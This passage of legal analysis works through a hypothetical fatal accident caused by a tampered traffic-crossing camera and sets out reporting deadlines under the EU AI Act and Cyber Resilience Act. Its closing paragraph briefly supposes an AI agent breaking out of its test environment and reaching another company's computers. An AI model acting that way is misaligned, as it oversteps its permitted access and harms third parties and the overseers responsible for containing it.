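Suppose the camera at the crossing reports an empty road, the lights change, and a car kills a pedestrian on 1 March 2028. Suppose also that the system is new enough for the AI Act to apply and that no exception applies. If the provider hears of the death that day, it must report it as soon as it suspects that its system was involved, and by 11 March at the latest. It can send an incomplete report first and add the cause later.

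The provider must also investigate. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause until it has informed the authorities. So if the weights no longer match their fingerprint, the provider can't reload them before telling the authorities, even to get the crossing working again.

Now suppose that at noon on 4 March the engineers conclude from the logs that an intruder changed the weights through a flaw in the camera's software. Under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer counts as aware of an exploited vulnerability once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The early warning is then due by noon on 5 March and the fuller notification by noon on 7 March. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The provider must also inform affected users and must still report the death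 to the market surveillance authority.

If the evidence remains ambiguous, the deadline for reporting an exploited vulnerability may never start. An "attack" verdict that is right 14 per cent of the time, like the one calculated earlier, would hardly count as reasonable certainty, though it would be a good reason to examine the logs. Because the 24-hour deadline starts only when the company is reasonably certain, the rule gives it an incentive to examine them slowly. The AI Act avoids this problem for deaths because its ten-day deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident, whatever the cause turns out to be.

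The maker of the example car would have to tell the authorities immediately if the detector posed a serious risk, whether the cause was a gap in the data or an attack. It could leave an attempted attack that posed no serious risk for the yearly security report, but the maker of the crossing camera might have to warn of a similar attempt within a day.

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the intrusion at Hugging Face reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so an agent could break out of its test environment and reach another company's computers without causing a serious incident if someone stopped it before it did any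 of the four kinds of damage.
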